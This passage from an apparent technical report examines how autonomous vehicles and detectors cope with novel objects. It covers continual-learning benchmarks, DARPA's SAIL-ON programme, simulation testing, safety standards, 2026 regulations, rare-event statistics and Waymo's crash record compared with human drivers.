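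A detector can lose all its accuracy on old classes when it learns new ones. In the nuScenes driving test by Li and colleagues, PROB scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 25.1% on types of vehicle, and OrthogonalDet scored 22.4%. After learning a second group of classes, both scored 0.0% on vehicles.

Developers have several remedies:

- Replay adds stored examples of the old classes to the training. With a tenth of the earlier data, PROB recovered to 27.2% and OrthogonalDet to 27.0%.
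- Pseudo-labelling uses the old model to label old classes in the new images, so that training doesn't treat them as background. *Knowing the Unknown* recommends this because replay alone doesn't correct the missing labels, though replay was clearly effective in the driving test.
- Freezing leaves the parts of the model that represent old classes unchanged and adds new parts. Li and colleagues did this without stored examples, and their score on vehicles only slipped from 28.1% to 27.8%. But if the frozen features can't distinguish a barricade from a fence, the new parts can't either.

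*REAL-OW* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses no stored images. It freezes a pretrained network and trains small add-on matrices. All stages share one set of matrices, and each group of new classes gets its own. This requires training 2.0 million parameters, compared with 39.7 million for similar detectors.

M-OWODB, the test on everyday photographs described earlier, adds 20 classes at each of four stages. The table shows mAP in percent for the old classes, then for the new ones.

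| Detector | Stage 1 (new only) | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 56.0 | 52.7 / 26.0 | 38.2 / 12.7 | 29.6 / 12.4 |
| NEST | 62.4 | 56.4 / 38.2 | 47.3 / 31.3 | 42.3 / 25.0 |
| REAL-OW | 62.6 | 59.4 / 38.7 | 47.7 / 31.2 | 42.8 / 26.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 72.1 | 72.4 / 51.0 | 61.6 / 41.6 | 56.0 / 34.3 |

Scores on old classes fall partly because the set of old classes grows from 20 at stage 2 to 60 at stage 4, and the later classes are harder. Comparing scores on the same classes before and after each stage measures forgetting better. NEST's score on the first 20 classes fell 6.0 points when it learned the second group. Its score on the first 60 classes rose from 41.9% to 42.3% when it learned the fourth. Scores on old classes can rise because a detector that learns "truck", for example, stops labeling trucks as cars.

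The scores on new classes are also low partly because the classes introduced last include forks and toothbrushes. When Zhang and colleagues introduced the classes in random order, NEST ended with 44.5% on old classes and 44.3% on new ones.

Li and colleagues lead the table mostly because they started from YOLO-World. That model already scored 53.7% and 33.9% at the last stage when given only the class names. The test therefore shows little about how well their method would learn an object absent from YOLO-World's training.

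A vision-language model trained to drive can forget objects it used to recognise, and the loss may go unnoticed if nobody tests for it. Mao and colleagues show that RecogDrive, a driving model, sometimes overlooked kerbs and rocks that its general-purpose base model had recognised. They found severe forgetting when training adjusted all the weights. Adjusting only a small part of them reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned to drive less well. A developer who teaches such a model about a new barricade therefore has to test it again on rocks, animals and other objects that are rare in the driving data.

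### Learning from a failed plan

Some research agents learn a new response during the task, without waiting for an update. In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022) tested one such agent on a simplified version of the Minecraft pogo-stick task, set on a 12-by-12 grid. The agent starts with a plan in which every action has an expected effect.

1. It carries out the plan and checks each effect. If an effect doesn't occur, the plan is stuck.
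2. It then learns a replacement for the failed action by trial and error. It earns 1,000 points for reaching a state from which it can finish the task. It loses 350 if it gets past the failed step but can no longer finish, for example because it has wasted materials. Every other step costs 1 point.
3. While exploring, it favours new objects, new actions and the action that failed.
4. It saves the successful behaviour and uses it whenever the same action fails again.

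Goel and colleagues compared this with two methods that had first learned the original task by trial and error. Policy reuse starts from the behaviour learned on that task, and actor-critic transfer also keeps the learned estimates of how promising each situation is. The table shows the average number of steps each method needed to adapt and its success rate afterwards.

| Change to the world | RAPid-Learn | Actor-critic transfer | Policy reuse |
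|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking trees requires an axe, which the agent must find | 2,350 / 95% | 98,000 / 90% | 557,000 / 92% |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 8,610 / 98% | 167,000 / 90% | 790,000 / 94% |
| Both changes, with the axe and water already in hand | 4,020 / 97% | 176,000 / 93% | 808,000 / 92% |
| The agent must scrape planks from trees | 6,820 / 86% | 68,600 / 93% | 193,000 / 94% |
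| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree | 28,500 / 95% | Did not adapt | Did not adapt |

The version of RAPid-Learn with the most elaborate exploration adapted in 10 to 240 times fewer steps, largely because it kept the rest of its plan and relearned only the broken part. In the scraping task, a version that explored at random did better, with 1,720 steps and 96% success.

Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles only novelties that make a plan fail. This is a serious limitation for learning to obey signals. A car that drives between two cones into a closed lane keeps moving towards its destination, so every expected effect occurs and it has no failure to learn from.

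### What SAIL-ON found

DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped fund RAPid-Learn. From 2019 to 2023 the agency also ran a larger programme, SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). In *SAIL-ON*, DARPA gives unfamiliar terrain and surprise actions by an adversary as examples of what military AI must handle.

Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe how ten teams built agents and six others tested them. The testers kept the novelties secret, since developers who know about a surprise can prepare for it. In each trial, an agent worked through a series of games or images, and at some point the testers changed the rules or objects without warning. A baseline agent that couldn't adapt went through the same series. One of the main measures was

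reaction performance = (agent's score after the change) / (baseline's score before it)

If the baseline won 80% of games before the change and the agent won 72% after it, the result is 0.9. The testers also counted how often agents reported a change before there was one.

The programme found that good performance after a change didn't directly depend on detecting it. For example, a Monopoly agent described in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) won 76.5% of its four-player games under the normal rules. In one group of hard changes, its detection accuracy was 48%, but it won only 28.9% of games, little better than the 25% that four equal players would average. In another group, its detection accuracy was 32% and it won 81.6% of games. Some changes evidently didn't harm its strategy. A later Monopoly agent, described in *Methods and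 Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023), faced more than 60 novelties and missed 20% of those at the hard level.

Describing a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt either. This is evidence against the proposal by Bing Liu and colleagues to choose each response from a description of the new object. But SAIL-ON's agents described novelties in general categories such as "object", "relation" or "event". A car needs more practical descriptions, such as "solid and moving towards my lane", and the programme's result is weak evidence about whether those would help.

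Holder and colleagues also report that people still outperformed AI agents in tests that altered the physics of a game based on Angry Birds. They acknowledge that the secrecy around the novelties makes SAIL-ON's results hard for outside reviewers to verify. The programme also ended before today's much stronger models arrived.

### Practising in simulation

RAPid-Learn's quickest result in the table took more than 2,000 steps, many of them mistakes. A car that learned about flaggers this way would drive past some of them when it should have stopped. Developers therefore let the software make its mistakes in simulation. By combining 100 recorded lane closures with ten speeds and ten cone spacings, they can create 10,000 tests. If the car brakes earlier in a test than it did in the recording, the simulated driver behind must react too, because in a plain replay that driver would continue as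 before and hit the car.

Developers can also create scenes that the fleet has rarely encountered, such as the Logic-6K images of roadside objects moved onto the road. People screened those images for realism, but a detector may still respond differently to a real object. The images contain no lidar data, so they can't be used to test whether a car would detect a thin chain.

Developers can also check whether a system trained in simulation works on real images. The *VOLA* system, described earlier, passed such a test. That supports using simulation for training data, but a safety test needs closer agreement between the simulator and the real world. A developer could record a real tyre on a road, rebuild the scene in the simulator and compare the two detection distances. If the software detects the real tyre at 50 m and the simulated one at 80 m, the car has 30 m more to brake in the simulator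 than on the road.

### Tested updates or learning on the vehicle

Learning offline gives people time to correct labels and check that the model still recognises objects it learned earlier. Every car then runs the same version, so test results apply to the whole fleet. But this process delays updates by weeks, and a faulty release can affect every car at once, as Waymo's August 2025 update did around school buses.

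Liu and colleagues argue that agents should learn on the job, without waiting for engineers to retrain them. In their example, a hotel robot photographs each new guest so that it can greet the guest by name next time. Getting a name wrong would only be awkward, but a car that concludes from a few stray cones that cones are harmless could kill a road worker. Pranksters could also teach such a car false lessons, and a fleet of 3,000 cars that learned separately would soon be running 3,000 different, untested versions of the software.

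A car can adapt in a more limited way by storing facts without changing its trained model. After finding a ramp unexpectedly closed, for example, it could record the closure for the whole fleet. The developer could let stored facts make cars more cautious but require a tested update before cars become less cautious. Each stored fact would also need an expiry time or a human review, or the fleet would avoid a growing number of streets that had reopened.

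## Judging whether the vehicle is safe around novelty

Before a company releases new software to its fleet, an assessor has to decide whether it is safe enough, including around objects nobody has thought to test. The assessor may work for the developer, a regulator or an outside auditor. No assessor can watch the car meet every possible object, so the decision depends on the developer's evidence.

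### What an assessor should ask for

1. The list of unfamiliar objects, signals and arrangements that the developer considered, with reasons for any it left out. A list with mattresses and ladders but no improvised road closures covers only obstacles.
2. Tests with objects and signals that the engineers have never seen. Someone else should choose them, as the testers did in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme. They should include pairs that need opposite responses, such as a fallen cone and a row of cones.
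3. Separate results for each combination of speed, light and weather, with the distance at which the car detected the object.
4. False-alarm rates from ordinary driving, with a record of how hard the car braked each time. These must come from the same software version and settings as the other tests, or the developer could report a cautious setting for one and a relaxed setting for the other.
5. Proof that a fix works on variants of the case that prompted it, and that the car still passes its older tests.

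The third request matters because averages can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose a car responds correctly in 99.5% of daytime tests but only 85% of tests in rain at night. If 90% of the tests are in daytime and the rest are in rain at night, the overall score is 98%.

For the fifth, a developer whose car drove between two cones can vary the cones' spacing, the curve of the road, the lighting and the traffic, and knock over a cone or two. If the new software passes 300 random variants, it probably fails on fewer than 1% of such variants, by a rule explained below. But if all 300 use cones, the result is little evidence of how the software handles closures made with barrels.

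### Hazards that nobody has listed

ISO 21448, a standard published in 2022, deals with harm that a system can cause while working as designed. For example, a car with a working lidar may still hit a chain if the beams pass above and below it. The standard sorts driving situations into four groups.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Routine driving | Chains across driveways, once Waymo had recognised the weakness |
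| **Unknown** | Odd scenes that the car happens to handle well | A closure layout that the software misreads and nobody has tested |

The developer changes the design or restricts where the car drives until the remaining risk from known hazards is acceptable. It must also search for unknown hazards through varied road driving, randomised simulation and expert analysis, so that engineers can work on them. The search continues after release because updates can create new hazards, as Waymo's August 2025 software did around school buses.

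Nobody can count the situations in the unknown groups, but an estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives some idea of how often new ones will turn up:

P(next object is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

The chance that the next unusual object will be of a new kind is about N₁/N, where N is the number of unusual objects recorded so far and N₁ is the number of kinds recorded exactly once. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual objects and 120 kinds have appeared only once, about 1.2% of the next ones will be of a kind it has never recorded. This estimate assumes that the fleet keeps driving in similar places and records the objects it meets. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

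UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020, is about how to present the evidence. Philip Koopman, the critic of Waymo's remote assistance mentioned earlier, led the drafting. The standard asks for a *safety case*, a structured argument that links claims about safety to evidence. For closed lanes, part of it might look like this:

- Claim: the car stays out of lanes that cones have closed.
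- Argument: it detects the cones in time, gives the closure priority over delay and minor hazards, and treats the lane as closed until the row ends.
- Evidence: detection distances in each kind of weather, planner tests with competing hazards, and tests with missing cones.

UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark. It also calls for developers to define *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show that a claim is false. If a developer claims that its cars enter fewer than one in 10,000 of the closed lanes they encounter, and they enter two of the first 1,000, the claim is almost certainly wrong, even if nobody was hurt.

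A developer can build a tidy safety argument on weak evidence, so the assessor should look for cases that contradict the argument. Waymo has its own safety case and checks each candidate release against acceptance criteria. After deployment, it uses its crash record to check that process.

### The rules in late 2026

The newest international rules follow the same approach. In June 2026, a UN vehicle forum voted for identical rules under two treaties. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, quotes a co-chair of the drafting group as saying the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

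| Rule | What it requires around novelty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (1958 treaty) | An approval authority reviews the safety case and audits the manufacturer | Not yet in force; expected in January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 (1998 treaty) | The same requirements, as a template for national law | Adopted in June 2026; each country decides whether to use it |
| US federal law | Crash reports and recalls, but no performance rule for an ADS | Rules in preparation |
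| California | Permits that the state can restrict, and duties towards police and emergency services | In force |
| China | A national rule that adds detail to the UN draft | Described to the UN forum in January 2026 |

Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The official notice of July 30 (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. That is unlikely, since CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the parties voted and all of those agreed.

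The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their systems are at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The draft quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires an automated driving system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving, and to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. This wording covers both a mattress and a row of cones, but it sets no detection distance or error rate, so the manufacturer has to define and defend what counts as good enough.

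Draft UK guidance from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), is more specific about officials. Manufacturers would need strategies to detect and respond to officials' instructions, such as pulling over, avoiding a road and not overtaking, the instruction a Waymo car missed in the traffic break on Highway 280. The instructions may come through lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. The summary doesn't mention hand signals, which led to one of Waymo's November recalls. Manufacturers may also meet the requirement through remote staff or by letting the officer drive the car.

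A second UK proposal clarifies that ordinary waiting, such as at an unprotected turn, does not break the rule against unreasonable disruption of traffic. The rules therefore cover needless stops as well as missed hazards, but again set no numerical limit. GlobalAutoRegs also lists at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

Countries can leave the global template out of their own law, but NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) notes that they must then explain why to the UN forum in writing. The law firm Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text. US vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a flexible safety case.

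In July 2026, the US government was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The head of NHTSA also told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). In September, NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) set out what city transport officials want from NHTSA's updated framework.

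NHTSA plans to assess driving skills with objective, repeatable tests, which makes results comparable. But once a test is public, developers can train for it, and its objects are no longer novel. NHTSA could avoid this by publishing the procedure but choosing the objects and cone layouts at random on the day of the test, from a large set that developers haven't seen.

California used its direct power over permits to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the state has not said when it will finish reviewing Waymo's corrective steps. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its cars within two minutes.

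### How many miles show that an event is rare

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a certain kind of event, such as a fatal crash. If these events happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of a clean record is

P(no events) = e^(−rn)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3, so

r ≤ 3/n

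By the statistical rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles without an event, we can be 95% confident that its event rate is below about 3/n per mile. Showing a rate below one event per 100 million miles therefore takes about 300 million miles without an event. This target matters because US traffic crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles. A single event during the test would raise the distance needed to about 474 million miles.

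Waymo's fleet was driving just over four million miles a week in early 2026, so 300 million miles would take almost a year and a half. The company will update its software many times in that period, and miles from an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. One way to allow for this is to count each old mile as a fraction w of a new one. Suppose a fleet has 200 million event-free miles on old software and 24 million on the new version, which is about six weeks of driving.

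| Value given to old miles | Effective miles | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1 (the update changed nothing relevant) | 224 million | One in 75 million |
| w = 0.5 | 124 million | One in 41 million |
| w = 0 (start again) | 24 million | One in 8 million |

The right value of w depends on what changed. Changing the voice that passengers hear hardly affects the evidence, but changing how the car predicts other road users' intentions does. Waymo made a change of the second kind in August 2025, and the miles its cars had driven before then did not reveal the school-bus fault that followed.

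The formula also assumes that events are independent, but Waymo's entries into closed lanes were clustered. If a fleet has encountered few different closures, a record without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than its mileage suggests.

### Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers

Waymo's newest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

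| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counted its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports federal rules require it to file. For human drivers, it used police reports and mileage estimates from the same areas, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Police never hear of many minor crashes, so Waymo raised the human rate for injuries, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the last difference in the table would be about 74% instead of 82%.

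The figures for serious crashes imply that Waymo had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Because three is such a small number, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of federal data from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often* reports that the analysis found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The comparison covers crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police.

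TechSpot also lists several reasons for caution:

- Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% for human drivers. Waymo's newer comparison adjusts for location, but that may not fully correct for a preference for slow streets within the same area.
- Nearly half of the miles were without passengers, so fewer people were in the car to be hurt. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone involved and that airbags deploy in empty cars too.
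- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, which is reasonable, but an alert, sober driver would be harder to beat.
- A higher share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes happened in the dark. This may only mean that its cars do more of their driving at night.

None of this comes close to explaining a 95% difference in serious crashes. But the reduction is much smaller for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these with injuries, 48% fewer than the expected 169, and they make up about half of its injury crashes. The data don't distinguish between the Waymo car being hit from behind and hitting the vehicle ahead, so they can't show how many of these crashes followed a needless stop.

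### Why a safe crash record can include closed roads

The cars that entered closed freeway lanes in 2026 hardly affect these figures, because the comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a work truck hit a barrier while avoiding a robotaxi, the crash would not appear.

Even if the comparison included closed-road entries, they would be too rare to change its overall result. If all 24 events described earlier had caused a serious injury, Waymo's total would rise from about three serious crashes to 27, still 53% below the 58 expected of human drivers. This figure is rough because some of the entries happened after June.

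Both facts can be true because crash rates average over all driving, and most driving involves no closure. Robotaxis avoid many crashes that human drivers cause by drinking or looking at a phone, but this doesn't protect a road worker who relies on a row of cones.

A crash rate also doesn't measure how carefully a car drove before a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and Waymo reported minor injuries. The comparison counts this as one injury crash. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby.

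Better measures for signals would divide failures by the number of times the car met the signal.

| Failure | Divide by |
|---|---|
| Entries into closed lanes or roads | Closures on the car's route |
| Failures to follow an officer or flagger | Encounters with people directing traffic |
| Minutes spent blocking emergency vehicles | Emergency scenes reached |
| Needless stops and hard braking | Miles driven, by type of road |

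For each entry, the company should also report how far the car went into the closure and how close it came to a worker. These figures would distinguish a car that stopped just past the first cone from one that drove through the site at 60 mph.

The number of closures has to come from a source other than the car, because the car won't count a closure it fails to recognise. Road agencies' work-zone records could identify some of the closures, and people could look for the rest in a random sample of recorded drives.

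This approach also needs far less driving. If the vehicles encountered 3,000 varied closures and entered none of them, the rule of three would put the failure rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A fleet that met 200 closures a night could reach 3,000 in 15 nights, while driving 300 million miles takes well over a year.

### Choosing a response to a defect

When a defect appears, the company or regulator can narrow the operational design domain, change the map, update the software or halt the service. The company needs different evidence for each measure before it relies on a fix or lifts a restriction.

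| Response | Best suited to | Main weakness | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the domain | A defect that appears only on certain roads or in certain weather | The fault remains and may appear elsewhere | Before lifting: withheld tests, then supervised driving in the excluded conditions |
| Change the map | A hazard at a fixed, known place | It misses new hazards and goes out of date | Before removing an entry: the hazard has gone, or the car handles it without the entry |
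| Update the software | A cause that engineers understand | It can create new faults | Before release: tests on variants and older cases. Afterwards: a lower failure rate per encounter |
| Halt the service | An unknown cause, severe danger or a fleet-wide failure | Riders lose the service, and cars already on the road still have to stop safely | Before restarting: a known cause, a tested remedy and a gradual return |

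Narrowing the domain is usually the best first step, since it can take effect within hours and doesn't require anyone to understand the cause. Waymo did this after its cars entered closed freeway lanes. But crews close city streets with cones too, so the company also has to show that the fault doesn't appear there, or that lower speeds make it much less dangerous.

Changing the map works better for a fixed hazard, such as a utility pole in an alley, than for a flood or a new work zone. If the car avoids a hazard only because it is on the map, the assessor should also test the car with that hazard removed from the map.

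Of the four, only a software update can correct the fault itself, but it needs the most evidence. After Waymo's June 2026 fix for construction zones, its cars still entered closed lanes eight times in the 37 days up to November 6, or about once every 4.6 days. At the same freeway mileage, a new fix would have to go about 28 days without an entry to show that it had at least halved that rate, and about 139 days to show that it had cut the rate by nine-tenths.

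A fleet that stays off freeways can't collect this evidence, and sending every driverless car back to collect it would expose road workers to the fault. Waymo's tests with trained specialists in the cars are a sensible way to avoid both problems. If a specialist takes over to keep the car out of a closed lane, the test should count as a failure unless the recording clearly shows that the software would have stopped in time.

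A gradual return limits the danger but makes evidence slower to gather. At a tenth of the earlier freeway mileage, it would take 280 days instead of 28. The company can shorten that time by sending the supervised cars to roads where crews have planned closures, as long as it varies the sites and reports every closure the cars encounter.
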